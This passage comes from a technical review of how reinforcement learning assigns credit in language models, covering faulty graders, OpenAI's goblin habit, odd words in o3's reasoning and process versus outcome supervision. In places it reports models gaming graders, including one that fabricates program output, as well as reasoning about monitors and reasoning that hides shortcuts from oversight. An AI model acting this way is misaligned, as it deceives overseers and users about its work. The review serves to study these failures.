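The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. Clay and colleagues trained models with random rewards on either 100 mathematics prompts or a broad set of 10,000 prompts on many subjects. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained on the mathematics prompts. When trained on the broad set, it barely changed on one mathematics test and got worse on another. An OLMo 3 model's score on school-level problems fell from 86% to about 32% after training on the mathematics prompts, but it lost only two or three points on tests of general knowledge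 and instruction following. After training on the broad set, its scores collapsed on all three tests. The two sets differ in size, subject and how often each prompt recurs, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the results.

Trait experiments would benefit from the same random-reward control. If a model writes more code under random rewards, an increase under correct rewards is poor evidence that writing code led to right answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies report a random-reward baseline.

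### Graders that pass wrong answers

Faulty graders test something different. Here the credit may match the reward perfectly, but the reward itself is wrong for some responses.

If the grader's errors are random, the training signal mostly survives. Suppose the grader passes a fraction $f$ of wrong answers and fails a fraction $g$ of right ones. Right answers then score $1-g$ on average and wrong ones $f$, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to

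$$J=1-f-g$$

As long as $J$ is positive, training still favours right answers on average, but more slowly. In one study with PPO, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, which leaves $J=0.2$. A Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model, however, collapsed with only 30% of the questions reversed, which the formula does not predict.

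Grading errors do much more harm when a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums of decimal numbers with a grader that passed any response containing a specific word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of otherwise normal solutions, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%, versus 85.6% with an accurate grader. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

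The "python" model wrote a short program, made up the program's output and gave that as the answer, rather than just adding the word to its usual solution. The reward required only the word, so the made-up output is a clear case of a trait that spread along with what the grader rewarded. The model already tended to write the word together with code, and once the word guaranteed full marks, nothing discouraged a wrong answer.

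The outcome also depends on whether the trigger reliably produces the false reward and how often the model uses it at the start. Gupta and Joshi report that a word did not become common when it produced the false reward only half the time. They also describe training with flawed program tests that inflated the training score by 8.4 points. Accuracy on new problems was essentially unaffected, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 updates.

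*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) examines why some of these errors spread and others don't. The researchers trained a network with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, such as $7\times8$, with 100 possible responses. The setup was small enough to compute every probability and the exact average update, without sampling noise. The grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem, and the researchers varied only how many problems shared that wrong answer.

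Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of accepted responses were wrong. The share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0% on average, with large differences between runs. With three times the learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points.

This happens because the problems share the network's parameters, so a problem that accepts the wrong answer raises that answer's probability on every problem, and a problem that rejects it lowers it. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing the error no longer mattered. Copying hints is similar in that one habit succeeds on some questions and fails on others. Li and colleagues used exact updates and two-digit responses, so neither noisy credit nor poor division of credit among many steps can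 explain their result.

This also affects which grader errors are most worth fixing. Li and colleagues compared fixing a shared error, where the grader accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, with fixing an equal number of scattered errors. Accuracy was 98.7% after fixing the shared error and 90.9% after fixing the scattered ones. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

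### What small models and toy tasks can show

Small experiments are useful for showing that a mechanism can work, because the researchers know the right answers, can change one condition at a time and can repeat the run. But they chose the hints, trigger words and loan rules themselves, so the results do not show how often such traits arise in ordinary training. The range of models is also narrow. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a model. Of these, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

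The easiest tasks probably make written reasoning seem less necessary than it is, because a model can apply a nationality rule or solve a short sum without writing anything down. For a proof that needs hundreds of steps, writing them out probably raises the chance of success, so even accurate credit would reinforce the written steps. Arditi and colleagues expect complicated strategies to require explicit reasoning, but they do not know how far this will hold as models become more capable.

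The responses were also short, limited to 56 tokens in the hint experiment and 512 in the loan experiment, whereas a critic's errors do the most damage in long responses with $\lambda$ below 1. None of these experiments measured a critic, and the PPO study varied errors in the reward but not in the critic.

None of these experiments compared uniform credit with accurate credit for individual steps under the same reward, either. Restarting the policy from points within each response, as in VinePPO, would allow that comparison. If a model still learned to copy hints with accurate credit, the habit would have spread because it raised the reward or because it occurred alongside success. If the habit disappeared, misattributed credit would be the better explanation.

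## What released models show

The researchers in these experiments chose the rewards and could observe the training. Outsiders studying a commercial model usually have only the text it produces and any explanation the developer offers. In April 2026, OpenAI published an unusually detailed explanation of a habit that had spread through several of its models.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with GPT-5.1, which came out in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

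Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", a ChatGPT personality option that added an instruction to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate for all other settings combined.

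A playful prompt explains some of that, but OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward was higher for the responses with either word.

The habit also appeared in responses that the reward never applied to. OpenAI gave the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but as training went on, use of the creature words rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt.

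OpenAI describes the growth in creature mentions as a feedback loop. A reward for playful style favours some responses that contain a creature, so the model writes more of them. Some of the model's responses then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given text, and the habit gets stronger. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The search also found frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

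In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. That model used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI relied on an instruction instead. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction bans mentioning a list of creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

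### A bad reward or bad credit?

OpenAI's comparison is good evidence that the reward favoured responses that mentioned creatures. It is weaker evidence that the reward favoured the creature words themselves, because a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout. OpenAI gives both explanations. It writes that it unknowingly gave high rewards to creature metaphors, but it also describes a feedback loop that starts with a reward for playful style and examples that happen to contain the tic, which would be trait hitchhiking. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in finished responses and scoring them again could separate the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test. The 76.2% figure also does not show how large the score differences were.

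Neither version requires misattributed credit, because accurate credit would still reinforce a word that the reward favours and would not stop a word from hitchhiking. Noisy credit may still have contributed, for instance by influencing why the model settled on goblins rather than another whimsical creature. But OpenAI does not name the training algorithm or mention a critic, and it does not report measuring the credit each token received.

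The evidence for transfer between prompts is stronger, and the equal proportions suggest how it may have worked. A language model gives every next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential function. Suppose training adds $c$ to the score of "goblin" in every context. Wherever the word is rare, this multiplies its probability by about $e^c$, whether it started at one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. The multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues showed the same kind of spread through shared parameters. Still, other rewards presumably acted on the prompts without the Nerdy instruction, and OpenAI does not describe a run that left out the Nerdy reward.

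It is harder to tell how much the reuse of model outputs contributed. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained mentions of the creatures, so the loop could operate. But GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI's remedy changed the reward and the data together, so even if a successor never mentioned goblins, we couldn't tell which change mattered more. Mentions also fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting, but that setting produced two thirds of them, so removing it would lower the total even if the model stayed the same.

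### Odd words in written reasoning

The written reasoning of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, contains some very strange passages. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical commentary, quotes "they soared parted illusions overshadow marinade illusions" and notes that OpenAI never explained such text.

Some of o3's unusual words have a meaning. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first but grew more common, and they increasingly referred to whatever might be monitoring or grading the model rather than to anything in the task's story. The researchers needed extensive manual reading to spot this. The model also used "Redwood", the name of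 an AI safety research group, more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment.

These words work like private jargon. If thinking about the grader helps the model score well, accurate credit assignment reinforces both the thought and the words that express it. An outcome reward does not push the model to use those words with their ordinary meanings.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put that last point into a theorem. They measure drift as

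$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $P$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows without limit as the policy stops writing things that people do write. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the drift below a fixed bound because it ties the whole text to examples. A reward for the final answer sets no such bound.

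Another of their theorems states that any limit on drift also limits the reward. This doesn't establish their conclusion that developers must lose some performance to keep reasoning readable, because drift is measured over answers as well as reasoning. A model that reasoned in flawless English and always answered correctly would have infinite drift, because people sometimes give wrong answers and it never would.

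Experiments have produced different results on whether making a model's reasoning more readable lowers its performance. DeepSeek's first version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and a reward for keeping to one language made the text more readable but lowered performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a study of small models in which a reward for accuracy alone destroyed language consistency, and adding a language reward restored it without reducing accuracy. DeepSeek trained with GRPO, which has no critic, so a model can drift even when there are no critic errors to cause it.

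Sullivan and Koller also trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school-level math problems, using either reinforcement learning (a variant of GRPO) or supervised fine-tuning. Other small models then tried to guess each final answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. For the Llama and Gemma models, reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from supervised training, even at similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller suggest that reasoning becomes harder to follow when a model learns something new, since Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Three models are limited evidence for that conclusion. Because the experiment compares two kinds of training, the difference may also arise partly because supervised training on tidy worked solutions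 made reasoning easier to read.

### Leftovers, hidden computation or later training

Private jargon does not explain strings like the marinade passage. One explanation is that the words happened to appear in successful responses, and training gave them credit along with everything else. This resembles vestigial reasoning, except that the words may never have had a use. Uniform credit for an irrelevant word cancels on average, so such words would become common only through luck, a biased critic with $\lambda$ below 1, or some association with success.

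The evidence for leftovers is indirect. Sullivan and Koller had their Llama and Gemma models read the reasoning of other runs of the same model. Reasoning from reinforcement learning was again harder for the models to follow than reasoning from supervised training. The runs had apparently drifted in different directions, as they would if the wording were a matter of chance. Yu and colleagues showed that outcome rewards can leave reasoning with little effect on the answer. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that deleting all the natural language from a finished chain of reasoning lowered the accuracy of a model reading it by less than two points. But words that a reader doesn't need may still have helped the model write the rest. None of these studies traced an odd word back to the credit it received.

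Illegible parts of a model's reasoning might still contribute to its performance. Sullivan and Koller describe a 2025 study by Jose, who found that removing these parts considerably lowered performance. This is the most direct evidence that the model uses such text, but the cuts also leave it with a kind of text it never saw in training, which could lower performance by itself.

Meaningless text can help a model compute. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer. On systems of equations, this filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy to 61%, from 31% when it answered immediately. Each extra token gives the network more positions at which to work. To check that the network used these positions, the researchers copied the internal state at the filler tokens from one problem into a second.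 This changed 34.7% of the answers, and the first problem's answer typically rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking.

However, the results with dots may not apply to odd words in o3's reasoning, such as "marinade illusions". Brauer and colleagues compared filler with no written reasoning at all, whereas o3's odd words appear among ordinary reasoning that already supplies plenty of tokens. The type of filler matters too. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested several types on a large Qwen model. Every type helped with counting variables and none helped with arithmetic. On multiplication, where the model normally scored about 90%, Fibonacci numbers helped slightly, while lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Since random words can evidently do harm, o3's words would need to be tested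 separately.

Other stages of training may also be responsible. Researchers with access to o3 from before its safety training saw much less of the extreme repetition at that stage. Milder oddities were already present, such as the aside "(makes illusions)" in one passage that Schoen and Nitishinskaya reproduce. Later stages can change written reasoning drastically. In a test that gave the model a chance to falsify a log, the share of responses that discussed monitoring or grading fell from 54.9% late in capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model. The researchers cannot yet tell whether later training removed this reasoning or only kept it out of the written text.

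The commentary that quotes the marinade passage suggests that o3's language may have formed under pressure to hide its reasoning from a monitor. It bases this on how the text looks and on OpenAI's research into this kind of training at about the same time. Developers can also apply such pressure by accident. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the models that scored responses had access to the written reasoning in some training runs for recent OpenAI models, and Anthropic has made the same mistake. These disclosures do not explain o3's language, but they describe mistakes that nobody could have inferred from the models' output alone.

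Some strange output may start before reinforcement learning. In 2026, fragments of gambling and pornography advertisements began to appear in ChatGPT's automatic conversation titles, after developers had seen similar text in Codex. *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 爱范儿, suggests that the cause is partly the model's token vocabulary, which contains pieces of such advertisements. This explanation is also an outside guess, but not every recurring oddity should be attributed to rewards.

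### What only the developer can test

A critic's errors could have contributed to any of these habits only if training used a critic. OpenAI's accounts of the goblins and of o3's vocabulary do not name the algorithm. If it was GRPO, which has no critic, such errors could not have contributed. If it was PPO, determining whether they did would require knowing $\lambda$ and the critic's estimates just before and after the odd words.

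A developer with the saved policy and the original grader could measure how much an odd word affects the grade by restarting some responses with that word and others with an ordinary alternative. Comparing the difference in grades with the average push the word received in training would show whether the credit was wrong.

To show that wrong credit caused the habit, researchers would need to compare the original training run with a second one that used the same rewards but assigned credit more accurately. The trait experiments also lacked this comparison. Several pairs of runs would be better than one, since Sullivan and Koller's models drifted differently when only the random seed changed.

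Outsiders can do none of this, and for some models they cannot even count the odd words, because they cannot see the full reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, its interface returns a summary of Claude 4 models' reasoning, not the full text. The published cases are also a poor guide to how common such habits are. OpenAI first counted goblins because one researcher happened to notice a few, and a habit that doesn't involve an unusual word could go unnoticed for much longer.

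## Experiments comparing process and outcome supervision

Since 2022, researchers have compared feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps. These experiments come close to isolating the effect of more accurate credit, but process supervision can change what training rewards as well as which parts of a response get the credit. For example, a right answer reached through a wrong step may no longer earn the full reward.

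### School mathematics with marked steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind published the first full comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's school-level math problems and measured both the share of problems with a wrong final answer and the trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. To measure trace error, people checked the steps for 200 correctly answered problems per model.

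The process-based models first learned to imitate the worked solutions that come with GSM8K. The outcome-based models started from a prompt with five worked examples. In each round of training, they generated 96 solutions to each problem and then trained on those that reached the right final answer. This method computes no advantages, but it still gives every token of a kept solution equal credit.

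Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models. After each step, the outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer will be right, and the process reward model predicts whether all the steps so far are correct. To train the process reward model, people looked for the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. At test time, each system generated 96 solutions for each problem and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

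| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers (%) | Trace errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Worked solutions, then final answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2 | 3.7 |
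| Worked solutions, then process reward model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

With a majority vote, training on final answers and imitation produced almost the same share of wrong answers. Training on final answers needed only one to four human-written tokens per question, while imitation needed hundreds. But the model trained on final answers made many more mistakes in the steps leading to correct answers. In one solution about face masks, it wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the correct total of 12.

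Uesato and colleagues report a trace error of 3.8% for their best process-based method and say that training directly on final answers achieves 12.4% at best. However, their table contradicts "at best", because it includes a model with a trace error of 3.7% that first imitated worked solutions and then trained on final answers. Much of the gap between 12.4% and 3.8% therefore comes from the worked solutions, and final-answer training did little harm to reasoning that the model had already learned from people.

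The trace error figures are also imprecise because the annotators often disagreed. Counting only the mistakes that both annotators marked lowers the 12.4% to 2.1%, while counting those that either marked raises it to 22.8%. The corresponding range for the 3.8% is 0.5% to 7.1%.

### Why an outcome-trained reward model narrowed the gap

The fourth row of the table is the most relevant to misattributed credit. This model had no human step labels and no worked solutions beyond the five in its prompt. The researchers kept the solution that the outcome reward model scored highest, instead of every solution with a right answer. Trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, closing four fifths of the gap to 3.8%.

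The outcome reward model, like PPO's critic, is trained to predict the final result at every step. Because it learns from many solutions, it can average out the luck in any single result. If a certain kind of mistake usually leads to a wrong answer, the model learns to give it a low score, even in the rare solution that reaches the right answer despite it. Filtering by the reward model's score therefore tends to remove such lucky solutions, which filtering by final answer would keep.

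Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a mistake at step 5 can make the training label for step 2 "incorrect" even though nothing at step 2 indicates the coming mistake. But the pattern was similar at the last step, where no later mistakes are possible. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it was easier for the model to recognize sound steps than to work out the answer itself.

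*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which this should happen. Suppose a model writes down its thoughts $Z$ about a solution before judging whether the answer is right. Let $D$ be the true verdict, $Y$ the correctness of each step, and $X$ what the model knew before it started to think. The argument comes down to the inequality

$$I(Z;Y\mid X)\;\ge\;H(D\mid X)-H(D\mid Z,X)-H(D\mid Y,X)$$

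The left side is the information that the thoughts contain about the steps, and each $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the verdict. The thoughts must contain information about the steps if the verdict is not obvious in advance, the model judges it accurately, and the correctness of the steps largely determines it. This is not guaranteed if the model can guess the verdict using a shortcut, or if wrong steps often lead to right answers.

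School mathematics meets these conditions unusually well, and Uesato and colleagues warn against generalizing from it. In other fields, bad conduct can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings would learn to reward manipulation.

The 85% agreement is compatible with the poor performance of PPO's critics in choosing between next steps, because it pools steps from different solutions and so does not measure whether the outcome reward model can rank several continuations of the same text. The outcome reward model also had 70 billion parameters and learned from 96 solutions per problem generated by a fixed policy, which is easier than following a policy that changes at every update.

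### Choosing the best of many solutions

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), from OpenAI, repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People labelled 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. The researchers used the labels only up to the first wrong step in each solution. They mostly had people label solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current process reward model rated highly. They estimate from a smaller experiment that this selection makes labels 2.6 times as informative.

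In the best-of-N test, a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and each reward model picked one for each problem. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

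The two large reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues added a more controlled comparison. They used the large process reward model in place of human annotators and trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label. The labels recorded whether each step was correct up to the first mistake, whether the large model classified the whole solution as correct, or only whether the final answer was right.

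Step labels worked best at every data set size. Using the large model's overall verdict on each solution also worked noticeably better than checking the final answer, because the model could reject solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. The advantage of process supervision therefore comes partly from not counting lucky answers as correct and partly from showing where the mistake is.

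Lightman and colleagues compared two reward models that score finished solutions, one trained with process supervision and the other with outcome supervision. They did not use either kind of feedback to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. One reason is that best-of-N selection does not assign different credit to different steps. The process reward model multiplies its probabilities for the individual steps into one score per solution, and the selection uses only that score.

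Selection also exploits a reward model's flaws much less than reinforcement learning does. Choosing the best of 1,860 solutions can make any particular solution at most 1,860 times as likely as before, while reinforcement learning has no such limit. If the reward model overrates some rare kind of text, hundreds of updates can make that kind of text the policy's normal output.

### Why outcome-only training spread anyway

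In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had tried process reward models while developing R1 and dropped them for three reasons. Steps were hard to define in general reasoning. It was also hard to judge whether a step was correct, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels did not scale. The policy also learned to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model in response took extra computation and complicated the training pipeline.

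DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, which agrees with Lightman and colleagues. It judged that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation. DeepSeek reported this in a short account of unsuccessful attempts, without a measured comparison, so the account shows what one experienced developer concluded but not how large the difference was.

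Answer checkers had meanwhile become an attractive alternative, because a program that compares an answer with the known one takes very little compute and is hard to fool. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards scale well when a checker exists, while process rewards give denser feedback but are harder to collect and easier to exploit. Uesato and colleagues had already found that outcome feedback produced about as many right answers as process feedback and needed much less labelling. For a developer who mainly wanted right answers, R1's large gains on AIME removed much of the remaining reason to label steps.

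### What step rewards should add up to

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common way to label steps without people, which is to restart a model from the end of each step and use its success rate as the label. Some of the trouble with step rewards arises because this label estimates the chance of success after the step, not how much the step changed that chance.

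The difference matters if training adds up the step rewards. In the four-step example, the chance of success was 0.4 at the start, then 0.4, 0.9, 0.3 and 1 after each step. If each step's reward is the chance of success after that step, the response's total reward is $0.4+0.9+0.3+1=2.6$. A policy could get a much higher total by restating the problem ten times after step 2, because each restatement would add another 0.9.

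Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that using any policy's advantage function as the step reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas using values can change it. They construct a problem in which the policy that maximizes the summed values falls at least a third short of the best possible reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. In text generation, a step's advantage is the change in value it produces, and these changes add up to $R-V(s_1)$ over a whole response because the intermediate values cancel, as in the $\lambda=1$ formula. The value at the prompt, $V(s_1)$, does not depend on the response, so the total is the terminal reward minus a constant. In the four-step example, it is $1-0.4=0.6$. A restatement that leaves the value unchanged earns no reward. The values can even come from another, weaker model.

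The proof assumes accurate advantages, and its guarantee weakens as responses get longer. If each step reward is the difference between one model's successive estimates, with the real score as the final value, the model's errors after the prompt cancel in the total. But if a model learns to output advantages directly, its errors need not cancel, and a policy can gain reward from any kind of step that the model overrates.

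Human labels for correct steps have a similar problem. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) considers a process of 100 steps that must all be correct, each with a 99% chance of success. On average 99 steps are correct, so the summed score is high, but the chance that all of them are correct is only $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$. A policy can also raise the sum by padding its response with easy, correct steps. Lightman and colleagues avoided this by multiplying the probabilities instead of adding them, although a product favours solutions with fewer steps.

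### Step rewards in training since 2025

Two results described earlier favour step-level credit in reinforcement learning, since VinePPO and the accurate critic of Manvi and colleagues both beat GRPO. Both methods derived step credit from additional final scores, without step labels, so they are still outcome supervision in the sense used here.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a similar method, PRIME, which derives step rewards from a model trained only on final results. PRIME keeps training that model on new responses from the policy. This addresses one of DeepSeek's objections, because the reward model can learn from responses in which the policy has begun to exploit it.

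Other experiments reward the quality of the reasoning. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about sound recordings. Given each recording, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote criteria for good reasoning about it and checked eight responses against them. It added new criteria at every training step, and the method dropped any that all eight responses passed or all eight failed, since these cannot separate good responses from bad ones. The trained model scored higher on three benchmarks than a wide range of open models, including several trained with outcome rewards.

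Part of that gain may come from the judge, a much stronger model that can hear the recording and so supplies information that a right-or-wrong check does not. The method also combines the outcome and rubric scores into one number per response and trains with GRPO, so every token in a response still gets the same credit. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) uses a similar design for school mathematics. Its process reward is the share of steps that match a reference solution, mixed in various proportions with a reward for the final answer. Such experiments test whether a different reward helps, but not whether more accurate credit for individual steps would.

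The audio experiment also shows how step rewards can go wrong. Longer reasoning satisfies more of the rubric's criteria, so the reward favours length even when the extra reasoning is redundant or invented. The researchers added a penalty that grows with the number of tokens. Scoring steps against a reference solution creates another kind of error, because a correct solution that uses a different method may match few of the reference steps.

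Learned step checkers also make mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that process reward models can be biased and badly calibrated, and tries to use them without losing the reliability of an answer check. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that even strong process reward models struggle to find the first mistake on two benchmarks, ProcessBench and DeltaBench. They argue that many checkers compare each step only with the text before it. A wrong assumption can look plausible when it first appears and cause a visible contradiction several steps later, so such a checker blames the later step.

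If training credits each step only with its own score, it penalizes the later steps where an error appears and does nothing to discourage the original assumption that caused it. A critic misattributes credit in the same way when its value estimate falls too late.

Another danger is that feedback on written reasoning changes what a model writes more than what it does. Google (October 2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts less openly but did not necessarily take fewer.

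Uesato and colleagues argue that process supervision can still be preferable where outcome supervision gives equally good answers, because it can remove the incentive to tamper with feedback. An assistant rewarded for a user's overall satisfaction at the end of many conversations can gain by making the user easier to please. If people instead judge each action by itself, a later change in the user's preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. This works only if the judges do not simply reward whatever led to a good rating. They must also understand the task well enough to recognize a good action, which becomes harder as models surpass them.

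Almost all the evidence comes from mathematics, where people usually agree on whether a step is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, call it an open question whether models trained to check steps in mathematics can find errors in medicine, law or biology. To help answer it, they collected long solutions in several fields, with experts' notes on the errors. Outcome checks are often weakest in such fields, so good step labels would be most useful there, but they are also hardest to obtain.

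### How much more data do outcomes need?

Experiments compare particular algorithms, so a poor result may only mean that the algorithm uses its data badly. Jia and colleagues instead ask how much information the data contain. An existing policy has produced $N$ responses of $T$ steps each, and the learner receives either a reward for every step (process data) or only the sum of those rewards (outcome data). In both cases, it must find a better policy without collecting more responses.

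Their method turns outcome data into process data. It looks for a step-reward function $r$ whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal F}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t^{i},a_t^{i})-R_i\right)^2$$

where $\mathcal F$ is a set of candidate functions that includes the true one. The learner can then use $\hat r$ with any algorithm that expects a reward at each step.

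One might expect this to fail, because errors can hide in a sum. If $\hat r$ overrates one step by 0.5 and underrates another by 0.5, the total is still right. A new policy that takes only the overrated step would then look better than it is. The theorem limits this danger. With probability at least $1-p$, the estimated performance $\hat J(\pi)$ of a new policy $\pi$ differs from its true performance $J(\pi)$ by no more than a constant times

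$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal F|/p)}{N}}$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the old policy did. For a fixed $C$, doubling the number of steps requires at most eight times as many responses for the same accuracy. Outcome data are therefore worse than process data by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

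The proof relies on different responses passing through the same state. Suppose many routes lead into a state and many lead out of it. If the errors in $\hat r$ varied a lot across the routes in, the total errors would vary too, because errors on the routes out cannot systematically cancel them. So if the totals fit well, the errors before and after each common state must be nearly constant across routes. A new policy that mostly visits common states therefore cannot add much error by combining the routes into and out of them in new ways.

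Text generation largely lacks this structure, because a state contains all the text so far and two different routes never lead to the same one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when they discuss a related training method, that coverage of states then amounts to coverage of whole responses. If a new policy makes each token in a 1,000-token response just 1% more likely, the ratio for the whole response is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. The theorem still holds, but the amount of data required may be impractical. Process data have the same problem, since in the worst case they also require a number of responses proportional to $C$.

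The theorem's process data also differ from human step labels. The theorem assumes that the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards. With a right-or-wrong reward at the end, all the earlier step rewards are zero, so revealing them would add nothing. A person who marks a mistake in the middle of a solution adds information that those rewards lack. The theorem is therefore a good argument against assuming that long tasks always need step rewards, but it does not show that human step labels are redundant.

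The original theorem covers only a fixed set of responses. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to a learner that collects its own data. They again find that outcomes are enough for efficient learning if a related coverage measure is small. But they also construct two-step problems in which learning from outcomes requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with the dimension of the reward function, while learning from step rewards remains easy. The gap between the two can therefore be large even when responses are very short.

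### Gaps that grow with the number of steps

Guo's (2026) doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, studies how many labelled solutions a model needs to learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Guo claims that for solutions with $n$ steps, learning from outcome labels takes about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as learning from step labels, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. The claim applies when different models can reach the same distribution of answers through different steps.

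This does not contradict Jia and colleagues, as Guo notes. Their theorem allows any polynomial factor, and $n/\ln n$ grows more slowly than $n$. The tasks also differ, since Guo's learner judges solutions and theirs improves a policy.

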